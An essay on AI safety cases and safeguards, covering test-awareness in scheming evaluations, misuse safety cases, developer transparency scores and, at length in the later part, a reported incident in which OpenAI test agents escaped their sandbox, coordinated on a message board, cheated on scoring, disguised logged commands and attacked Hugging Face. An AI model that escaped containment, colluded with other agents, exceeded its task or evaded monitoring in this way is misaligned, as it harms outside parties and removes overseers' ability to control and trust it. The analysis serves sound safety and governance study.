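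*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) turns these worries into claims that a developer has to defend: that the test requests represent what real users would ask, that the tested safeguards are no stronger than those in the live product, and that the model behaves in the test as it does in deployment. The last claim is becoming the hardest to support, because a model may be able to detect that it is being tested.

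### When the model recognises the test

Test results can be misleading if an AI model behaves better whenever the task looks like a test, just as drivers' speed near a speed camera is a poor guide to their speed farther along the road. This distorts a comparison less when the safeguard is outside the model, as the confirmation box is, because the agent is equally likely to recognise the test in both runs. It distorts the comparison more when the safeguard is a change to the model's training, because the training may make the model behave better, make it better at spotting tests, or both.

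In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published a study of training meant to reduce scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. The method, deliberative alignment, teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it acts. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites the result as a fall in scheming from over 10% to under 1%. The paper treats this result as an argument that the training reduces a risk, and suggests that the developer may accept the remaining scheming as residual risk.

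A fall that large is impressive, but the two percentages alone don't show whether the model behaves better or only recognises more of the tests. Suppose a model schemes in 2% of the tests it recognises and 12% of those it doesn't. If training changes neither rate but raises the share of tests the model recognises from 20% to 80%, its overall scheming rate falls from 10% to 4%.

| | Recognised as a test | Not recognised | All tests |
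|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4 of 200 (2%) | 96 of 800 (12%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| After training | 16 of 800 (2%) | 24 of 200 (12%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |

The headline rate falls by 60%. In real use, where the model has no test to recognise, it would scheme as often as before.

The same arithmetic limits how much of the drop recognition can explain. Suppose a model never schemed when it recognised that it was being tested. For recognition alone to cut the scheming rate from over 10% to under 1%, the share of tests the model did not recognise would have to fall by more than nine tenths, for instance from 80% to less than 8%. If the model sometimes schemed even in tests it recognised, that share would have to fall further. A smaller rise in recognition could explain only part of the drop.

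Researchers can try to separate the two effects by sorting the test runs, as the table does, and comparing runs of the same kind. To sort them, they can read the reasoning that the model writes before it acts and mark the runs in which it mentions being tested. This takes little work but has two flaws. A model may recognise a test without writing that down. The tests it fails to recognise may also differ in kind, perhaps duller ones with less opportunity to scheme, so the groups may not be comparable.

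Researchers can get better evidence from an experiment in which they run the model, before and after training, on two versions of the same task, one with obvious signs of a test and one without. If training lowers the rate of scheming in the version without the signs, the possibility that the model is just recognizing a test becomes a much weaker explanation. The model may still pick up on signs that the researchers did not notice, so records from actual use remain a valuable check.

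A good result for one model also does not carry over to the next. OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the new model was not always honest with users about what it had done. The blogger thezvi quotes the interview in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A developer who had relied on the earlier model's results would have missed the increase in deception.

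### How a safety case connects the evidence

A developer can use a comparison to answer one question about one safeguard, but a developer deciding whether to release a model has dozens of results of mixed quality on many risks. In a safety case, the developer links each result to the relevant harm and safeguard.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two forms of the argument. In an inability case, the developer shows that the model is not capable enough to help anyone cause the harm. Once a model has the dangerous capability, the developer needs a control case, which shows that safeguards prevent people from misusing it. An inability case needs no evidence about safeguards, so a developer whose model later gains the capability has to start work on safeguards almost from scratch.

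Clymer and his co-authors, from Redwood Research, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, worked through a control case for an imaginary developer. The developer's assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it answered every request. The safeguards include training the model to refuse, filters on requests and answers, identity checks and account bans. Paid testers try to get past these safeguards, and the developer records how long each tester spends and how many harmful requests each one gets answered.

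The developer then has to judge whether that much effort would put people off. Clymer and colleagues estimate the yearly harm as:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful attempt, f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t. Safeguards work by adding delay. The same answers give someone the same chance of success whether or not the assistant is protected, but extracting them from a protected assistant takes longer, so more people give up before they have them.

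The developer calculates R for a world with the protected assistant and for one with no assistant. The difference is the risk the product adds. Suppose, for example, that there are 50 attempts a year and that anyone who persists long enough has a 10% chance of success.

| | Time needed | Share who persist that long | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 200 days | 1% | 0.05 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 60 days | 20% | 1.00 |
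| Assistant with safeguards | 150 days | 2% | 0.10 |

The assistant adds 0.95 successes a year without safeguards and 0.05 with them. If the developer had set its limit at 0.1, it could release the protected version. But if 4% of people would persist for 150 days, the protected assistant would add 0.15 and exceed the limit. Nobody can measure that percentage directly, so the decision to release could depend on an expert's guess.

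The paper calls its calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but argues that it is still generally more useful than no model. Writing out the argument also makes the weak evidence easy to find. The testers' results support the claims about how hard the safeguards are to evade, but the claim that the developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month rests on the developer's own stated policy, the weakest kind of evidence in the ranking. The claim that the model behaves normally under test rests partly on a judgement, made in May 2025, that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. A developer using the same argument for a later model would need new evidence for that claim.

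The method suits harms that take weeks of effort. In one simulation, risk takes three months to pass the limit after someone finds a way around all the safeguards, so a month is enough time to respond. The support agent, however, could wrongly delete a record in less than a second. A promise to fix problems within a month would help little there, and the argument would have to rest almost entirely on what happens before the deletion.

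### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for making a safety case before a developer trains a model with reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains that the guidelines apply to the model's training, not to its later use inside or outside the company. They cover alignment (getting the model to act as intended), containment (limiting what it can reach) and monitoring.

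Each area connects a risk to a safeguard and to evidence. A model might learn to cheat because cheating earns rewards, so OpenAI recommends penalising attempts to exploit the training environment, then testing the model's behaviour separately. A model might escape its sandbox, the closed environment where it runs, so developers should strengthen the sandbox and have partly trained versions of the model attack it. A model might also do something harmful that nobody notices, so developers should have a live monitor that alerts a person and can pause the run, and keep tamper-proof records for investigators. OpenAI also advises developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block a run. These steps would directly address the problem in the scheming example.

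Several senior managers would review the safety case, and each could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, lists the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist among the reviewers. The managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. These rules address a weakness of the Nimrod safety case, which an adviser endorsed without reading the reports behind it. Managers whose pay and promotion depend on the safety case have more reason to read it, though they may also want the run to go ahead.

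OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be difficult to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Seven weeks later, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases and that it evaluates both models and safeguards before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. These are the company's own statements about its policy and practice, and an outsider would learn much more from the safety cases themselves and their evidence.

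### The charge of paperwork

The main objection to AI safety cases is that they can become paperwork, as the Nimrod's safety case did. Safety engineers call this "paper safety", and Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering at the University of York, think much of the work on AI safety cases is at risk of it. In their view, AI researchers have borrowed the document and left out most of the process. They describe a developer who builds the model, tests it just before release, finds nothing bad enough to stop the release, and then writes an argument that the model is safe. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that tests are only one part of the case for its safety.

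They also discuss a more sceptical position, which they attribute to the AI safety researcher Greenblatt, that safety cases make people reason worse and developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence. The developer starts it before building the system, records each hazard and how it was addressed, and keeps revising the case until the system is retired. A developer who finds a problem early can still change the design, rather than facing mostly pressure to explain it away the week before launch.

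This reply seems right about the method, and it gives a fair way to judge OpenAI's proposal. The proposal starts before a training run, when the developer can still change the environment or the rewards, or decide not to train at all. That improves on a case written at release. But the proposal covers one stage of development, and Feakins and colleagues warn that separate cases for separate stages can miss problems that arise from the connections between them. A reward that teaches a model to finish tasks by any means may seem harmless in a sealed training environment and cause trouble only once the model can access a customer's database. OpenAI's November account covers research, internal use and release together, which may help if OpenAI uses the evidence from each stage in the next.

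Thezvi thinks that full adoption of OpenAI's list would put the industry far ahead of where it is, but that completing every item would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. A list can cover only the risks that someone has thought of, and a more capable model may pose others. Starting earlier does not solve this, because a developer cannot test for a hazard that nobody has imagined. It can look for unexpected failures in real use and lower its confidence each time it finds one.

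## What does the public record show about risks, plans and safeguards?

A developer can test a safeguard by running the same tasks with it on and off, but outsiders usually see only what the developer decides to publish. Several groups of researchers have scored those publications company by company. Many of their criteria happen to correspond to one of the five claims, so the results give a fair idea of where public evidence is lacking.

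### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model is a large AI model that companies use as the base for many products. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) and other institutions have scored the developers of these models on 100 indicators, each a yes-or-no question about whether the company has published a certain piece of information. In 2023, they gave separate points for describing, demonstrating and evaluating mitigations, so a company could not earn full marks just by listing its safeguards.

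*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on transparency. Seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, wrote their own reports. The researchers compiled reports on the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, from public documents. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The average score was 40.69 out of 100, and the range was from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM.

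Five of the indicators follow a risk most of the way from identification to effect:

| What the company had published | Companies (of 13) | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| The risks it considered while developing the model | 9 | Risk identified |
| The mitigations it applied in post-training | 8 | Measure in place |
| Which mitigation addresses which risk | 5 | Measure in place against a stated risk |
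| An evaluation of what the mitigations achieved | 3 | Measure changes behaviour |
| Code and prompts for repeating that evaluation | 0 | The same claim, open to outside checking |

Post-training is the later stage of training, in which a developer shapes how the model behaves, for example by teaching it to refuse dangerous requests.

The scores show where each company fell short. Meta listed risks but no mitigations. DeepSeek, Google and Writer listed both but did not say which mitigation addresses which risk. AI21 Labs and Amazon did, but published no evaluation of the mitigations. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published one, and none of them released what an outsider would need to repeat it. The largest drops, of three companies each, came at linking mitigations to risks and at letting outsiders check the results.

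The eight companies that listed mitigations say they have implemented them, but no configuration record supports those claims. The three companies that published evaluations earned the point for giving the public some evidence of their mitigations' effects, whether the mitigations worked well or badly, so the table doesn't show how many companies have effective safeguards.

None of the indicators in this group covers the fourth claim, that the safeguard operates where the risk arises. A company could train its main model to refuse dangerous requests, publish a good evaluation, and serve some customers an older version without that training, and it would lose none of these points. An indicator elsewhere in the index, on whether a company publishes statistics about how often it enforces its usage policy, comes closer because such statistics summarize logs.

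IBM's detailed report gives a score for each of seven kinds of harm, including 0.87 for deception and 0.81 for leaking personal information, where a higher score is better. Customers can see from these scores where the model is weakest, but not how much IBM's mitigations contributed, because there are no matching scores for the model without them. The scores that Wan and colleagues reproduce are also labeled Granite 3.0, while the model being assessed was Granite 3.3. IBM may well have results for both, but readers would have to ask IBM before relying on these scores.

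Companies averaged 75% on the indicators for safeguards in products and tools for outside developers, against 37% on those for mitigations in the model itself. They scored higher on the first group partly because they could earn some of those points with documentation, such as advice to other companies on using the model responsibly. Like Railway's project-limited tokens, such advice protects only the companies that use it.

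A company can also earn a point without anyone checking its practice. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, a company earns the point on web crawling by disclosing its crawler's name and how website owners can opt out. OpenAI names its crawler, GPTBot, and explains that owners can block it with a standard file on their site. An owner could check the server's logs to see whether GPTBot stays away, but the point does not depend on that check.

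The average fell sharply from 58 in 2024, but the researchers also changed the test, so the drop alone doesn't show that companies did less safety work or were less open about it. The researchers wrote 55 new indicators, kept only nine unchanged, and made several of the others stricter. They also added companies. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse, so some real decline is likely, but these totals don't show how much of it concerns safeguards.

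### Promises to the White House

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have people attack their models in search of flaws (red-teaming), to protect unreleased models from theft, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. These promises are proposed measures, so the next question is whether the companies put them in place.

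Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording. They looked for evidence of each indicator in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, making 480 judgements in all. They left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so a company could earn a point only through its own disclosures.

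The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The worst results by far were on the security of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Someone who steals the weights can run the model on their own computers, without the developer's filters or account bans. This commitment has three indicators: cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff can reach the weights. Companies averaged 17% on it. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned any points, and the other 11 companies scored zero.

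These scores are stronger evidence for some indicators than for others. A company that pays outsiders to report flaws has to advertise the scheme, so anyone can confirm that it exists. Outsiders cannot see a programme for catching disloyal employees, so a point for it rests on the company's description. Another indicator is whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams, and it is hard to say what evidence would settle that. At best, then, the study provides evidence up to the third claim. None of the 30 indicators measures whether a harm became less likely.

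The study also cannot show that the commitments changed what companies did. A company that ran red-team tests in 2022 and was still running them in 2024 would get full credit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that companies publish a report, six months after making a commitment, on what they did differently because of it. They also concede that some commitments did not suit every signatory, such as weight security for companies that mostly do not develop models. This explains some of the zero scores, but it does not excuse a company for signing a commitment that did not apply to it.

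### What safety frameworks promise

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards it will then apply. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies for the organisation SaferAI. It used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion. Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34%, Cohere had the lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

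These scores are low partly because the standard is high. The researchers call it aspirational and note that other industries took decades to develop the practices it contains. But they also calculated that a framework copying the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from leaving out commitments that at least one competitor had already written down.

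A framework is a plan, so the scores concern the second claim. They measure how precise the plan is, and the frameworks are least precise on the details someone would need to test a safeguard later. Stelling and colleagues looked for measurable targets, such as keeping the rate at which attackers get past a model's protections below 1%. No company scored above 10% on such targets for safeguards against misuse.

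The frameworks also contain little evidence that the safeguards would work. No company scored above 25% for showing that its safeguards against misuse would meet its own thresholds. Meta commits to stress-testing its misuse safeguards, but only for models it is not considering for external release. Measures against loss of control, where an AI system acts outside human direction, scored lowest, with a median of 6%. Most companies described research they hoped to do, which is reasonable for an unsolved problem but does not yet amount to a proposed safeguard.

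Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, in which staff who are independent of the decision-makers check whether the company's risk processes work. Microsoft scored highest, with 50%, for placing its framework under its existing internal audit, although it did not make clear whether the auditors would examine AI risks and safeguards or only procedure. Commitments to outside review were more common. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for promising yearly external audits of its compliance. Anthropic scored 75% for roughly annual reviews, but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore find that Anthropic had followed every step of its policy without judging whether the safeguards reduced risk. All 12 companies scored zero on letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

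Two companies revised their frameworks while the researchers were working, and both weakened the wording. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. By August it had dropped that commitment and said only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had listed the evidence it would use to monitor its safeguards after release, including misuse incidents and the results of continued testing. It replaced the list with a general reference to monitoring. Neither company clearly explained the changes. Their internal practices may be no weaker, but outsiders now have less to hold either company to.

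Individual scores warrant some caution. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. The scoring also involves judgement, since the line between "partially" addressing a criterion, worth 25%, and "moderately" addressing it, worth 50%, is not sharp. The researchers published their reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can check it for favouritism. Anthropic's score is for a version of its policy that the company replaced in February 2026, when it removed its commitment to pause unilaterally.

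The rankings also depend a good deal on what researchers score. OpenAI got 83% on the White House commitments, 35 out of 100 on transparency and 33% on its framework. IBM had the highest transparency score in the history of that index but was one of the 11 companies that scored zero for weight security in the earlier study. Either company could look careful or not, depending on which score is quoted.

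### Asking the companies

Another way to find out what companies do is to ask them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes an AI Safety Index that grades developers. According to Stelling and colleagues, the index has 33 indicators in six areas and covers much more than safety frameworks. It ranks Google DeepMind ahead of Meta, whereas Meta's framework scored one percentage point higher than Google DeepMind's in the SaferAI study.

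For the July 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute (2025) sent companies a survey. In one question, it asked whether a formal, written policy requires the company to tell outside authorities if a model fails the company's own safety tests so badly that its framework forbids release, even if the company will never release the model. A company could answer that it had no such policy, that it would notify a regulator, that it would notify a regulator and also inform the public once that was safe, or something else.

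This is a good question because it is about a written rule with a specific trigger and a specific action, rather than an attitude. A company that answers yes discloses something it might never have put in a framework. But a truthful yes shows only that the policy exists, not that the staff who run the tests know about it or that anyone has ever sent such a notice. Other answers are much vaguer. One company wrote that it had "multiple teams across safety research", which describes its staffing but no particular safeguard.

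Surveys are also the main source on the far larger number of organisations that use AI without developing it. In its April 2023 survey for *The State of AI in 2023*, the consultancy McKinsey asked which risks organisations considered relevant and which they were working to mitigate. Of the 913 respondents whose organisations had adopted AI in at least one part of the business, 56% said their organisation considered inaccurate output from generative AI a relevant risk, but only 32% said it was working to mitigate that risk. For cybersecurity, the figures were 53% and 38%.

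Even if every organisation working on inaccuracy also considered it a relevant risk, at most 57% of those that recognised the risk were doing anything about it:

32 ÷ 56 ≈ 0.57

At least 43% were therefore doing nothing, if the answers were accurate. The equivalent figure for cybersecurity is at least 28%. The gap was probably smaller there because most large organisations already had a security team and budget, while few had anyone whose job was to catch a chatbot's mistakes.

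"Working to mitigate" could describe anything from a committee's first meeting to a finished safeguard, so the 32% is closer to a count of proposed measures than of working ones. The respondents were individuals answering for whole organisations. An executive might not know about a filter that the engineers had installed, which would make the figure too low, or might not want to admit that there was none, which would make it too high. "Relevant" is just as broad, and an organisation may reasonably accept a risk that it considers relevant but small. The survey also dates from the early months of generative AI in business, before many companies had given AI agents access to their systems. It is good evidence that organisations recognised risks sooner than they acted on them, but a poor guide to the size of the gap today.

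### Undisclosed or absent?

The main objection to the studies of developers is that they measure what companies say rather than what they do, so they can miss an excellent safeguard that a company never mentions. This objection is correct, and the researchers raise it themselves. Wang and colleagues point out that, apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised the White House to publish anything. Stelling and colleagues warn that a company with strong internal practices and a thin framework could score below one with weak practices and a detailed framework.

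There is direct evidence that companies sometimes do not disclose things that exist. In 2024 AI21 Labs told the transparency researchers how much data it had used to train its model, and OpenAI named its provider of computing power. In 2025 AI21 Labs did not give the amount and OpenAI declined to name its provider, although training a model requires both data and computing power. OpenAI had also published an account of how it enforced its usage policy, with automated detection, human reviewers, warnings, suspensions and bans. It said much less about enforcement when it later released its o3 model, but this does not show that it had stopped banning people.

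Researchers also miss published information. When Wan and colleagues sent companies their provisional scores, the companies corrected or added to their disclosures, and the final scores were 9.7 points higher on average. For the six companies that had not written their own reports, the researchers also had an AI agent search the same kinds of public sources. It found information that the human team had overlooked on an average of 13 indicators per company, and missed information that the humans had found on eight. A zero can therefore mean that the safeguard is absent, that it exists but the company has not described it, or that the researchers did not find the company's description.

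At least some of the companies that first scored zero for weight security probably already had protections they had not disclosed. By the end of 2024, only five of 16 companies had published anything that earned a point from Wang and colleagues. In the 2025 transparency index, eight of 13 companies earned the point for disclosing how they protect their weights. IBM was among those that went from zero to a point. The two groups of companies overlap only partly and the criteria differ, so the results are not directly comparable. But Wan and colleagues attribute the better result to new disclosures that their index prompted.

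How much a developer's silence should count against it depends on how likely it would be to publish test results if it had them. Suppose that 70 out of 100 developers have tested their mitigations and that 40% of those publish the results. The silent developers are then the 42 that tested without publishing and the 30 that never tested. The chance that a silent developer has tested is 42 in 72, or about 58%, which is only a little below the 70% for all developers. But if 90% of the developers that tested published their results, only seven of them would be silent, and the chance would fall to 7 in 37, or about 19%.

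Nobody knows the true publication rate, but the transparency index provides some evidence. Twelve of its 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, while only four tested their models' risks before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues suggest that this is because capability results help to sell a model, while risk results could expose the company to lawsuits. The incentive to publish results showing that a safeguard works should fall somewhere in between, because they would reassure customers, but reporting a 90% success rate also means disclosing a 10% failure rate. Silence about a safeguard's effect therefore seems to be moderate evidence, though far from proof, that the company has no good result to show.

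Companies give other reasons for withholding information. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic told the researchers that the information was proprietary. Google argued that details of its computing power and model design could help competitors, or help attackers reverse-engineer its models. These are reasonable concerns, and a full description of a filter would be useful to someone trying to get past it. But they apply much less to a statement of which risk a filter addresses, which products it covers and how often it failed in tests. Anthropic and Google both disclosed enough about protecting their weights to earn the point for that indicator, even though secrecy has an obvious use there.

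A company can also publish a commitment and not keep it. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the cyber capability thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and that the final framework, published in August, did not include those thresholds. A policy's score, whether high or low, therefore doesn't prove whether a safeguard is in place.

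Some of the findings hold despite the objection because they are about the documents themselves. If a framework contains no measurable target for a safeguard, the company has not committed to one there, whatever its engineers use in private. If a company has not released the code and prompts behind an evaluation, outsiders cannot repeat that evaluation exactly. So the studies do show how much an outsider could confirm in 2025 when a company said publicly that it had dealt with a risk. For most of the 13 companies in the transparency index, an outsider could confirm that the company had listed the risk and described a measure. For ten of them, there was no published evaluation of whether the measures changed anything.

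The studies also show that companies withhold much of this information by choice. IBM and OpenAI answered the same 100 questions in the same few weeks, and IBM scored 95 points to OpenAI's 35. IBM and the other two top scorers, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, whose lawyers and security staff want to know what they are buying. Wan and colleagues think this demand explains much of the difference. But having business customers does not guarantee openness, since Amazon, which the researchers put in the same category, scored only 39.

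## What happened when the risk was known and the safeguard was missing or failed?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The public record is much fuller than usual. In August, OpenAI published a technical report that gives dates for what its staff saw, which safeguards were running and what the company changed. Outsiders can therefore check separately whether OpenAI had noticed the risk and whether its safeguards were running.

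Each agent was a copy of a model with tools and a task from ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. A few agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public, but most ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release.

The main independent source is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of what agents thought and did, relying heavily on an OpenAI model to read them. OpenAI set the period they could investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and the agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of safeguards. METR can therefore confirm much of what the agents did, but not OpenAI's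 later claims about what would have stopped them.

### What OpenAI knew, and when

The agents could install software from a shared internal service. They also used the service to reach the internet and leave messages for one another, neither of which OpenAI had intended.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the shared service | Around this time, a team noticed disallowed internet access |
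| 26 June | Gained administrator control of the service | No response recorded that day |
| 27 June | Probed the internal network | Responders traced an alert to an evaluation; on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders found the administrator-level compromise, took the service offline and applied fixes |
| 7 July | Began new cyber tasks | Evaluations resumed |
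| 8 July | Found another way to the internet | No alert recorded |
| 11–13 July | Compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems | No alert recorded |
| 19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own research infrastructure | An alert led staff to begin stopping the evaluations |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face |

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

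One OpenAI team knew in late May that the company's models were reaching the open internet, though The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* attributes that knowledge to the company as a whole. The responders who investigated the June alert also found that agents were exchanging messages. But OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered. A dated entry in a risk register, such as "agents can reach the internet through the package service", would have been specific enough to act on and would have given those leaders a way to learn what their colleagues had found.

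### Safeguards that covered products but not research

The agents in this test lacked several safeguards that OpenAI's products had. In those products, filters block dangerous cyber requests and standing instructions tell a model to stay within its task. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, a second model can also review risky actions before they run.

OpenAI left out the filters to measure what the models could do without them. This is a reasonable way to run a capability test, but it left the company heavily dependent on the sandbox. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it had concentrated them on its staff's use of coding agents and gave research workloads less attention. OpenAI could truthfully have said that it had filters and monitoring, even though neither covered this test in the way a customer might have assumed.

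After the incident, OpenAI tested some of the missing safeguards. It measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym, first with the plain instructions it uses for research models and then with production settings. It found that the rate could be more than 100 times lower with production settings. OpenAI also gave its reviewing model some records from the incident and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

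OpenAI reported these findings itself and describes some of the experiments as preliminary. "Could fall" may describe the best result rather than the typical one. OpenAI credits the large drop to the ChatGPT set-up in one passage and to the Codex set-up in another, and it reports a ratio without the underlying rates. It also does not say which model it tested. OpenAI told METR that it had locked away the research model after the incident, even from its own researchers, so the result may come from a different model. METR thinks the filters would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it did not test this.

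Even a 100-fold drop might not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI launched so many agents. METR puts the number in the tens of thousands. Suppose there were 20,000, and 5% would have compromised infrastructure without the production settings. That would be 1,000 agents. With the settings, the rate would be 0.05%, or about 10 agents. If the agents acted independently, the chance that at least one did so would be:

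1 − (1 − 0.0005)²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%

The agents in the real incident did not act independently, which made a single success more dangerous. One found leaked Hugging Face credentials and posted them where the others could use them. The production settings might still have helped a great deal, since ten agents would have been easier to contain than a thousand and might have had no message board to join. But judging how much protection the settings offer requires knowing the number of agents and the rate of misconduct, as well as the size of the drop.

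### Isolation that was in place but did not hold

The sandbox was supposed to make up for the missing safeguards. A configuration record would have correctly shown that OpenAI had put it in place and that the workloads in the incident had no direct internet access. The weak point was the shared service, which OpenAI had deliberately let the agents use to install software and in which the agents found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's other network controls stopped some attempts. On 9 July they blocked one agent's request to reach the internet, and the agent then went through the shared service instead.

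The agents were also supposed to be isolated from one another. METR found that about 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to METR, their main goal was to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it. Agents identified the attack as outside their assigned task and joined anyway. METR thinks that together they reached goals that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached, even over a long run. A risk assessment that considered only one agent in one sandbox would have missed what the agents could do together.

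OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj gave a public talk on sandbox design on 1 July, according to The Stack, a technology news site. He warned that a model might try to take control of the machine it was running on in an overzealous effort to help, and he recommended running each agent in its own small virtual machine. On 20 July OpenAI made such machines compulsory for every workload in the affected research environment, which suggests that some had been running without them. That would be another gap in coverage, though stronger isolation of each agent would have done little about a service that the agents had permission to use.

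Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security firm LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents did not need that access, because people or other agents outside the sandbox could have put approved software in a read-only location. OpenAI says its controls balanced security against usefulness, given the threat as the company understood it then. After the attack, it removed the service from the environment. The removal supports Keirstead's point that OpenAI had an alternative to trusting the service, but it does not prove that the service was unnecessary, because OpenAI had also shut down much of the work that used it.

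An auditor would probably call this a design failure. The sandbox could contain the agents only if a complicated piece of shared software had no serious flaws, and OpenAI was testing models' ability to find such flaws.

### An alarm that led to no stop

On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents probing the network, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation. They found that the agents were using the shared service as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. The activity continued for another week, until the agents overloaded the service and it failed.

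OpenAI does not explain this advice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) criticised the omission in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, writing that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. One plausible reason for the advice is that the alert came from a hacking test, and the responders may have felt that they had explained it once they found its source. Probing a network is alarming when an office computer does it, but it may look normal in an evaluation that asks agents to attack software. However, the task did not call for agents to contact one another or to move through OpenAI's network, and the responders had found evidence of both.

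OpenAI also reports that its present monitoring of models' reasoning, had it been running in July, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That page might not have prevented the breach, because someone would still have had to act on it. OpenAI had two weeks between the alert of 27 June and the breach, and did not use that time to stop the evaluations. It introduced its 30-minute rule for serious alerts after the attack, and it is still working out who has the authority to order a pause. Those changes to the response may matter as much as the better monitor.

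A second escape suggests that the response still needed work. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that an agent left its sandbox during a training run on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. No court has tested the allegation. The escape appears to be the September breach in which a person began reviewing the alert three minutes after it arrived. Both accounts could be true if the review took two hours and nothing paused the run in the meantime.

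Monitoring also depends on records that the agents may be able to change. In at least 96 of the records that METR examined, agents had made a command look different from the one that ran. All the cases METR found were small experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless those monitors use a different record from the one METR received.

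In *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the Associated Press reports that, according to the state, OpenAI said in October that some agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The claim that the new monitor would have given a day's warning therefore depends on the agents not disabling it or suppressing its alerts.

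### A fix that left another way out

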